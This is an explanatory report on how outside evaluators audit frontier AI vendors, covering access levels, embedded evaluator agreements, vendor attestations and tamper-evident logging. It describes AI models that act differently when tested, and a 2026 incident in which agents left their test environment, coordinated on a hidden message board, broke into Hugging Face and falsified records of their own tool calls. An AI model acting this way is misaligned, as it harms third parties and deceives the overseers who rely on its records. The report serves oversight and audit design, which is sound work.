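Evaluators need far fewer queries to detect rare behavior if they can see log-probabilities. Suppose the model should decline to say whether a named patient has diabetes, but answers "yes" one time in 1,000. An evaluator who sees only the replies needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. An evaluator with log-probabilities can get the probability of "yes" from a single query, as long as the API reports tokens that unlikely. For a longer reply, the evaluator can multiply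 the probabilities of its tokens, but the result covers only that exact wording.

Fine-tuning helps an evaluator find out whether a skill is missing or only suppressed. The evaluator trains the model briefly on examples of a task and tests it again. A large jump in the score suggests the model already had most of the skill. The training may also have taught it something new, so a careful evaluator would train a weaker model on the same examples and compare the results.

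Activations may help with a harder problem, which is that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes this from earlier research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Such a model might behave perfectly during a test and reveal nothing in its text. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) therefore accepts black-box tests as a preliminary check but argues for deeper access when the concern is deception. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* says that looking inside a model can also help explain its behaviour.

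The vendor can provide all of this access without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which the evaluator uses an API to run some grey-box and white-box tools on the vendor's machines. The vendor can give evaluators temporary accounts, limit their access to what the task requires, and record what they do.

Evaluators can use training records to find out when a behaviour began and what encouraged it. Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments" that examine saved checkpoints, datasets, the rewards the model received, and records of its attempts at training tasks (rollouts). They would also cover how the developer responded to warning signs. John Steidley of Palisade Research says in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that a model might do well on a test of whether it resists being switched off, but that only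 someone with the training data can tell whether the developer had trained it to pass that test.

Internal documents help evaluators interpret their own results and notice what the vendor's tests left out. One useful document would describe the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI says the harness can change key aspects of a system's performance, so an evaluator who builds a poor one may underestimate the model.

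Interviews can reveal problems the evaluator wouldn't have known to look for. Staff "help you find your blind spots", says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The hospital's evaluator might learn in a ten-minute conversation that the filter misses patients' names in scanned handwriting, which a benchmark of typed questions would not have shown.

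### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, and suggest when each might be suitable:

| Level | Model access | Information about the model | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
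| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the test results |

They wrote the levels partly to interpret the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. The Code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On this reading, a vendor could offer black-box access and very little information and still claim to follow best practice. They add that the standards may change.

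Their framework also covers how long evaluators have access before release, which may be no time, less than a week, or more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. If a fault in the evaluator's software makes the model fail its tasks, the low score looks just like evidence of safety, and in so short a time the evaluator may not be able to find the fault and rerun the test.

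Evaluators also benefit when the vendor keeps the tested version available after a newer one replaces it. Other researchers can then repeat the test and check that the vendor didn't publish only its best runs.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Stosz and colleagues wrote in 2025, sets minimum operating conditions instead of levels. One of them, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access needed therefore depends on the question. For the hospital's question about patients' details, an account with the filter on and another with it off might be enough, while a claim about training data would require training records. A vendor and an evaluator can disagree about what is sufficient, and the standard doesn't specify when each method of access is necessary. A common minimum at least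 saves them from negotiating every term from scratch.

The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* measure how much confidence a whole audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at the second level rely mainly on direct evidence and assess the company as a whole. For example, they might examine how it allocates its computing power or the records of its safety decisions. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their findings.

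An evaluator could therefore have white-box access and still produce an audit with low assurance. They might study every activation in a model the vendor picked for them without confirming that customers use the same one. Findings can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when a condition fails. A finding about the hospital's filter would lapse when the vendor changed the filter, if the auditor was told about the change.

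### From release testing to embedded evaluators

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about their safety. OpenAI had already given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates, according to its response to a survey published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025).

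Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release is too late, because vendors use their models internally long before releasing them, and a dangerous model could do serious damage in that period. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a test of the finished model wouldn't reveal gaps in those procedures.

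Apollo cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during development, so a final test could not have caught it. It is less clear whether evaluators embedded in the company would have prevented it. Apollo has an interest in the answer because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

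In a small trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI has told them that it patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified the fixes. The trial suggests that even two outsiders can find flaws the company's own staff had missed.

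In September, Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the minimum conditions for such evaluations. Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

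Anthropic has since chosen Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator. On 14 October METR published a proposal for a "control assessment", which would examine how a company supervises its own models. OpenAI linked to that proposal a month later, when it announced a preliminary agreement for METR to assess its monitoring. On 18 November TecnoAndroid reported that OpenAI appeared to be the first company to put embedded evaluation into practice.

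### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The resources include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible staff. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord of September.

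| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; in a separate assessment, OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the run; the scope of the monitoring assessment was still under discussion |
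| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are sufficient | A study in 2027 of how OpenAI uses the results in release decisions |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results. METR will be able to question checkpoints from the run and read its rollouts and monitoring records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's commitment that METR can choose its own searches and experiments within the agreed limits. The Goodfire agreement is the least like an audit, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire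 declined. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and it seems obvious that this should include acquisition offers.

Apollo's terms are the best documented. Its team will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them.
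4. If a model reasoned about doing it, somebody could detect the reasoning.

The claims closely follow those proposed six weeks earlier in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), so the evaluator had real influence on the questions. Apollo's access fits the claims fairly well. It can examine rewards and training data for the first claim, question models and checkpoints for the second, and read records of flagged behaviour for the third. For the fourth, it gets the reasoning that OpenAI has retained from training runs.

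If all six people work full time, the pilot will take about 100 person-weeks, compared with about six for the trial by METR and Redwood. That should leave time for Apollo to correct and repeat its tests.

The restrictions matter most for the third claim, because showing that something never happened requires complete records. Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods agreed with OpenAI. Suppose a model had tried to subvert its controls in one month out of twelve, and Apollo could examine three of those months. If Apollo picked the three at random, it would have a 25% chance of including the month of the attempt. If OpenAI knew about the attempt and negotiated to exclude that month, the chance would be zero. Apollo could truthfully report that it found no attempts in the periods it examined, and readers would have to notice that the finding didn't cover the whole year.

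The pilot also mixes the access levels defined by Charnock and colleagues. UA.News describes Apollo sending queries to intermediate checkpoints, which is black-box access, while the training records are close to comprehensive information on the chosen subject. A regulator that asked only for "AL2" or "AL3" might miss this combination, so it would do better to specify model access, information and time separately. The pilot resembles the second assurance level of Brundage and colleagues in its length and use of direct evidence, but it covers only part of the company.

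### How the terms compare with the promise

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to WXPR. The phrase is vague because employees don't all have the same access. A reasonable test is whether an evaluator who finds a lead can follow it without asking the company for permission, as an employee on the same project usually could.

Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo must also go through the company to follow up on confidential information. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage the employees with the most to report, because OpenAI would learn who they were before they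 could raise a concern privately.

Von Arx adds that only two of the four organisations seem to have real permission to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Messages written at the time would be better evidence of how staff reacted to a warning than interviews, because people forget and may be more careful in front of an evaluator. Slack also contains a lot that is unrelated to safety, but OpenAI could have exposed much less by offering a search of the channels for a particular training run.

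OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, or because supplying it is technically infeasible. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, but Apollo can't easily check that OpenAI keeps to this, since Apollo would need to see the withheld data to judge the reason. An outside arbiter with access to the data could settle such disputes.

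Defending the programme, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use. The access could be both deep and narrow if an evaluator gets very sensitive material on a limited subject.

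Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements and approves of the choice of evaluators, but he concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House accord but not the September pledge, so he suspects the company is retreating to a weaker promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. When he wrote on 28 November, the programme was too new to have produced any results.

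The critics are right that this isn't employee-level access. There is no agreed standard for what evaluators should receive, as OpenAI says, but that doesn't explain why it promised more in September than it signed in November. The terms have improved since the summer in at least one respect. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their public summary, whereas Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe its own conditions and limits as essential to the agreement.

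### Signed statements from the vendor

Even with generous access, an evaluator will be unable to verify some facts. The vendor can sign a statement about those facts, and the evaluator can decide how far to rely on it. Such statements are also an attestation interface, although they come from a company rather than a chip.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an assurance checklist, a written list of points for the vendor to confirm because METR could not establish them by testing the model. A fixed list makes it easier than a conversation would to ask every vendor the same questions and to notice a missing answer. But the vendor still supplies the answers, so a checklist needs a safeguard against false ones, such as documents the evaluator can sample or a penalty.

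Apollo's agreement uses statements differently. Suppose that an OpenAI employee tells Apollo's team that the company never trained a certain model on tests of resistance to being switched off. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish this on the strength of the conversation. It has two options:

- It can establish the fact independently, for example by searching the training data if those are within its agreed access.
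- It can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation. If OpenAI signs, Apollo can publish the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There is a good argument for this rule, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal request gives the company a reason to check before anybody relies on the answer. The attestation also makes the company, rather than one engineer, responsible for the statement. The rule's weakness is that the company controls what becomes public. The redaction rule stops OpenAI from removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but the attestation term, as Apollo describes it, contains no similar limit. If an employee described a serious failure and Apollo couldn't prove it from records, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined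 to confirm something.

How much readers can learn from a refusal depends on how often the vendor refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose Apollo thinks there is a 20% chance that the employee's statement about the training data is false, and that OpenAI would never sign a false statement. If OpenAI also declines to sign 25% of true statements, say for confidentiality, then after a refusal the probability that the statement is false is

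0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%

If OpenAI declines only 5% of true statements, the probability rises to 83%. A vendor that refuses often can therefore hide a damaging refusal among routine ones. Evaluators could make this harder by publishing how many attestations they requested, how many the vendor declined, and the vendor's reason for each refusal.

A signed statement also needs precise wording. "We did not train on the test" could refer to one checkpoint or to every model in a family, and the signer might have searched the data or only asked a colleague. OpenAI says a useful evaluation report should specify the claim behind its setup, and the same standard would suit OpenAI's attestations. A good statement would name the model version and the period covered, describe what the signer checked, and commit the company to correcting it if new facts emerge.

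It could also include the hash of the checkpoint, so the evaluator would know which file the statement is about. If the hospital's inference receipts later showed the same hash, the hospital could connect the statement to the model answering its requests. Both would still have to take the company's word for what happened during training, because the hardware would only confirm that the file was the same.

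## What should be logged, and who should be able to read it?

During a security test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents set up a shared message board, although the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a nearly complete set of transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning, only on the last visit.

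OpenAI's logs contained most of what the researchers needed for the investigation, but the researchers couldn't search them directly or fully trust them. Outside evaluators should be able to search a vendor's logs of its internal use. Logs about customers contain other people's secrets, so most of their content should stay sealed until somebody has a reason to open particular entries.

### What the investigators were missing

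OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much of the activity they covered, METR picked messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It could do this because OpenAI had saved the board, where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, separately from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the supplied transcripts covered roughly 30% of the messages.

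For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. This time METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 86% and 97%.

The researchers learned only on the third visit, from the fuller set, that agents had falsified some records of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small experiments, but METR can't rule out that it missed subtler ones.

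The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing available. The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In their tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest about nine hours. Resets of the agents' working environments had erased an estimated 3% to 4% of their activity. METR thought it unlikely that agents had deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board, but couldn't rule it out.

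An index of every run and the shared services it contacted would have let the researchers find the relevant agents on the first day. Instead, they had to ask OpenAI for each dataset, and Reuters reports that the fuller set arrived after they pointed out gaps.

The researchers would still have had far too much to read, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, later wrote that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

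Better logs alone wouldn't have prevented the attack, because OpenAI did not act firmly enough on the warnings it had. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that responders traced to agents using an internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline and restricted access to it, then resumed security tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July, the day after a third alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an account of missed signals.

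OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. To check whether they do, an outsider would need a log that includes the alert, the time somebody read it, and the decision.

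### What to record about a run

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype that records each action an agent takes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies what investigators would need to test each possible cause of an incident. The table combines their lists with the lessons of July, for an agent that fetches laboratory results for the hospital.

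| Record | In the hospital's case | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the agent asked for each result | The order of events |
| Model version | A fixed version name and, if available, a hash of the weights | Which model acted |
| Configuration | The system prompt, filters, tools and permissions in force | Whether a safeguard was off |
| Prompts | The doctor's request and every document the agent read | Whether an instruction hidden in a document misled the agent |
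| Tool calls | The action the model proposed and the command that ran | Whether the two differ |
| Results | The laboratory system's reply, or an error | What the agent knew at its next step |
| Approvals | Who approved the action, when, and what they saw | Whether the agent had permission |
| Monitor alerts | The alert, who read it and what they decided | Whether anyone could have intervened |

If one agent gives work to another, both records need a common reference so an investigator can follow the request. The log should also record changes to an agent's stored memory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving agents, points out that manipulated text may be gone by the time anybody looks.

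A separate system should record what ran, because an agent that can write to its own log can also falsify it. For example, if a hospital's laboratory system keeps its own list of the requests it receives, a false entry in the agent's transcript will not match that list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

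Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared queries on their fields with text searches of ordinary logs. When they looked for decisions by safeguards, every result of the structured query was relevant, compared with about one in 77 results of the text search. When they looked for work that one agent had passed to another, about one in 13 text search results was relevant. METR's researchers had to use an unreliable model for much of this kind of searching.

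Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary information, and vendors may forbid customers to store it. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have it because it can reveal why an agent misunderstood a request or decided to cheat. The July transcripts support Ezell and colleagues, because the reasoning in them showed that many agents knew the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A vendor should therefore keep the reasoning from its own internal runs. Customers of the large vendors get at most a summary, so requiring them to log the full text would be of little use.

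### Customers' logs and vendors' logs

The hospital can log its own side of every request without the vendor's help, because it knows which doctor asked for a summary, what text came back and what happened to the patient. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends that organisations such as hospitals also record who acted on a model's output and who could have overruled it. It also recommends a register of standing agents that records a named owner, a purpose and an expiry date for each. It cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, although the figure is rough and a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

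*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist that would also suit the hospital. The checklist covers whether the log contains only metadata or the full text, whether it identifies outside models and their versions, and who may read, query or export it. The hospital can record only the version name that the vendor returns, so it can't use this log to settle a dispute about which weights produced a summary.

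The vendor's logs about its customers could help with that by showing which configuration answered a request, whether a filter intervened, and whether other customers had the same problem. The hospital should be able to read the entries about its own requests, and a regulator may need entries from many customers. The log should also include a dated list of the model versions, system prompts and filter settings in service, which contains no customer data. Such a list would have helped regulators who wanted to know which version of Grok produced sexualised images of minors. The vendor could publish the version names and hashes and show the prompts only to regulators.

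Logs of a vendor's internal use are the hardest for outsiders to replace. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that outsiders can observe signs of a released model, but not of one used only inside the company. Regulators can't reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what the company uses them for. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal system that OpenAI never intended to release and only a few employees used.

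Embedded evaluators should have routine access to these logs, with a search tool that covers every run. Customer privacy is a weak reason to refuse, since internal tests mostly contain artificial tasks. Vendors can protect trade secrets by controlling where evaluators read the logs and what they copy.

### How a tamper-evident log works

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, which *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses to record every decision about an agent's tool calls:

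1. The recorder writes each event in a fixed format, so that the same event always has the same hash.
2. It numbers the event and hashes it together with the previous record's hash: *hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *eᵢ*), where *eᵢ* is the event.
3. From time to time, it sends the latest hash to somebody outside the organisation.

If somebody edits record 3, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 4. Whoever controls the whole database could hide the edit by recalculating every hash from record 3 onwards, but the chain would then no longer match the hash held outside. Without that outside hash, the chain offers no protection against its owner.

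To confirm that record 3 belongs to a chain of a million records, the auditor has to recompute almost the whole chain. A Merkle tree makes this check much faster. Suppose the log has eight records with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₈. The recorder hashes them in pairs to get *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈, hashes those in pairs to get *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈, and hashes these two to get a single root, which it publishes.

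An auditor who has record 3 and the root needs only three more hashes, *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. They compute:

- *h*₃ = H(record 3)
- *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)
- *h*₁₂₃₄ = H(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)
- root = H(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the published root, record 3 was in the log when the recorder published the root. The auditor hasn't seen any of the other seven records. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

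Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the two designs. Their recorder chains the events, builds a tree over each batch, and hashes each batch's root together with the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible break. The recorder added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. In tests, mostly on artificial workloads, it detected all the edits, deletions and reorderings they tried, and also attempts to show different histories to different people.

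Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the roots on a public blockchain, which cost $2.30 for 100,000 events in batches of 100. Organisations without an agreed third party may need this. The hospital and the vendor already have a contract, so they could name an evaluator or a public log to hold the roots instead. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this may well be cheaper and simpler.

If OpenAI had deposited a root for the message board every hour, METR could have checked whether anyone had altered the earlier messages. This would not have exposed the falsified tool calls, because a tamper-evident log would have preserved them exactly as the agents wrote them.

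### Missing and false records

Like a set of inference receipts, a tamper-evident log can't show that it is complete. It also can't show that an entry was true when it was written. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system doesn't guarantee completeness, and that the system can protect only the older entries once an attacker controls the machine. *Mandato* (2026), a similar design for agents that act under signed instructions, claims that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the operator. This can be true only of the records that entered the chain, because an agent that bypassed the recorder would leave no gap in the numbering.

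Certificate Transparency, which *Mandato* cites as a model, discourages companies from leaving records out of a log. The records are certificates, which web browsers use to check that they have reached the real site. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and obtained false ones for Google's sites. Google engineers then designed a system of public logs, built as Merkle trees. Companies can still issue certificates without logging them, but browsers such as Chrome and Safari now reject a public website's certificate unless it comes with signed promises from approved logs to include it.

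The logs let a website's owner search for certificates in its name and find any it didn't request, though they don't themselves establish that a certificate is legitimate. Independent monitors also check that no log has changed or deleted past entries.

The hospital's software could follow the browsers' rule and refuse any summary that arrives without a log's signed promise to include it. An inference receipt would be natural to log. The public log would contain only hashes, and the hospital could compare the entries for its account with its own records to find any that didn't match a request it had made.

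When a vendor uses its own model internally, no outside customer, such as a hospital, can refuse an unlogged reply or recognise a false entry. The vendor could design its tools to act only after a separate recorder has confirmed the log entry. Evaluators could then compare records from independent systems, as METR did with the message board and the transcripts.

An evaluator could also compare the vendor's logs with records from cloud firms. Ansari cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues that computing providers act as record-keepers for regulators. If a cloud firm's records show 10,000 hours of GPU time and the vendor's log of runs accounts for only 9,000, an evaluator should ask about the rest. This wouldn't work for a vendor that runs its models in its own data centres.

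### How long to keep logs

The first message that OpenAI found on the improvised board dates from 12 May, 68 days before the 19 July alert that led to the discovery. If the company had deleted its logs after 30 days, investigators could not have traced the behaviour back to its start. *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives six months as the minimum for keeping logs, which would have been enough here. An incident report should also stop the deletion of related records, however old they are.

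Longer storage also exposes more data to theft, so many customers want shorter storage. If the hospital chose OpenAI's Zero Data Retention, for example, its own log would probably contain the only full copy of a disputed summary. Retention terms vary by vendor, product and contract, so the hospital should find out in writing whether the retention period covers the filters' decisions as well as the text, whether exceptions exist for suspected misuse, and whether it can ask the vendor to preserve a record after an incident.

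A vendor can delete text without breaking a tamper-evident log. In *aiAuthZ*, the log's chain covers hashes of the content and the decisions made about it, and the system encrypts the content it stores. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content and adds a record of the erasure. An auditor can still confirm what was decided, but nobody can recover erased content, such as a patient's details, from the log.

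### Outside access without exposing customers

Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs, because each request may contain something personal. The least intrusive solution is to give outsiders only metadata, such as times, version names, filter decisions and tool names. A regulator could then see that the hospital's filter was off on a certain day, but not whether a summary disclosed anything.

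*Mandato* goes a little further and replaces sensitive values with hashes that the operator can later match to the originals. The operator should add a random number before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash "diabetes: yes" and "diabetes: no" and see which one matches. A vendor that keeps no text could then keep the hash, and the hospital could later produce the summary and prove that it matches the hash in the vendor's log.

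For questions about many customers, a regulator may need only totals. The vendor, or a program in an enclave, could count how often the filter failed last month and return the number. But even totals can reveal information about individuals. A regulator who asks for the count with and without one patient's records learns about that patient from the difference.

Adding random noise to each answer reduces this risk. Noise that usually changes a figure by no more than 30 hardly matters if the total is 12,000, but it makes a total of five useless. The regulator also has to accept a limit on queries, because averaging many answers removes the noise. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can still recover sensitive information from data that organisations have aggregated or stripped of names.

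Investigating a serious incident usually requires the text itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, which the recorder derives from a batch key that is in turn derived from a master secret. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys, which can't decrypt any other event. But the operator holds the master secret and can refuse to hand over the keys. It can also lose the encrypted text. Publishing the roots doesn't solve this, because a hash can't restore a missing record.

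A contract could therefore require the vendor to store the encrypted text with a host and divide the master secret among the vendor, an evaluator and a regulator, so that any two of them can open a record. This would prevent the vendor from blocking an investigation alone and the regulator from reading customers' prompts alone. Investigators, rather than the vendor, should choose which records to open, using an unencrypted index of the metadata. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the first selection and left out roughly 70% of the relevant activity.

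## Why do vendors limit access, and how strong are their reasons?

Vendors limit access to protect trade secrets, stop rivals from copying their models, prevent dangerous leaks, protect customers' privacy and save staff time. There is some evidence for each reason. Together they justify keeping weights, training methods and customers' prompts from the public, and supervising the evaluators who see them. But a fixed version name, a hash of the weights or a notice when the filters change would reveal almost nothing, so these reasons don't justify refusing them to the hospital.

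Most of the reasons are also commercially convenient. A vendor that withholds its training data to protect a trade secret also avoids questions about what is in the data. The reason may still be true, but an outsider should ask exactly what the vendor would lose by granting a particular request.

### Trade secrets

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show this material to outside evaluators and let them publish evidence and conclusions.

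The evaluators would then know the vendors' secrets. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who review several companies could do this by accident, by using what they learned at one company when they review another.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with other outsiders, including financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. The comparison is weaker for research secrets, because a rival can't do much with another company's accounts, but an evaluator who has learned why a training method works could explain it to a new employer in minutes. Brundage and colleagues want much deeper audits, but they accept that many details should often remain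 confidential and recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and industry.

Vendors and evaluators have disagreed more over what evaluators may publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

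Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters' sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's answer confirms part of what they said. Reuters also saw a contract that lets a vendor stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the vendor's consent.

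A week later, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted content. The announcement came a month before OpenAI signed its November agreements, so TecnoAndroid was probably wrong to call OpenAI the first company to put embedded evaluation into practice.

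Even with good terms, the two sides may disagree about what counts as a secret, because information about a model's risks can also be valuable to competitors. Suppose the hospital's evaluator discovers that the model invents diagnoses because the vendor trained it on artificial patient notes generated by a faulty program. The vendor might consider the program a trade secret. The hospital could manage with the error rate and a warning about which patients the errors affect, but other researchers would need to know about the program to check the explanation.

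METR's analysis of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, raised this problem on a larger scale. It found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's response: "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic withheld what was driving the speedup because it was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

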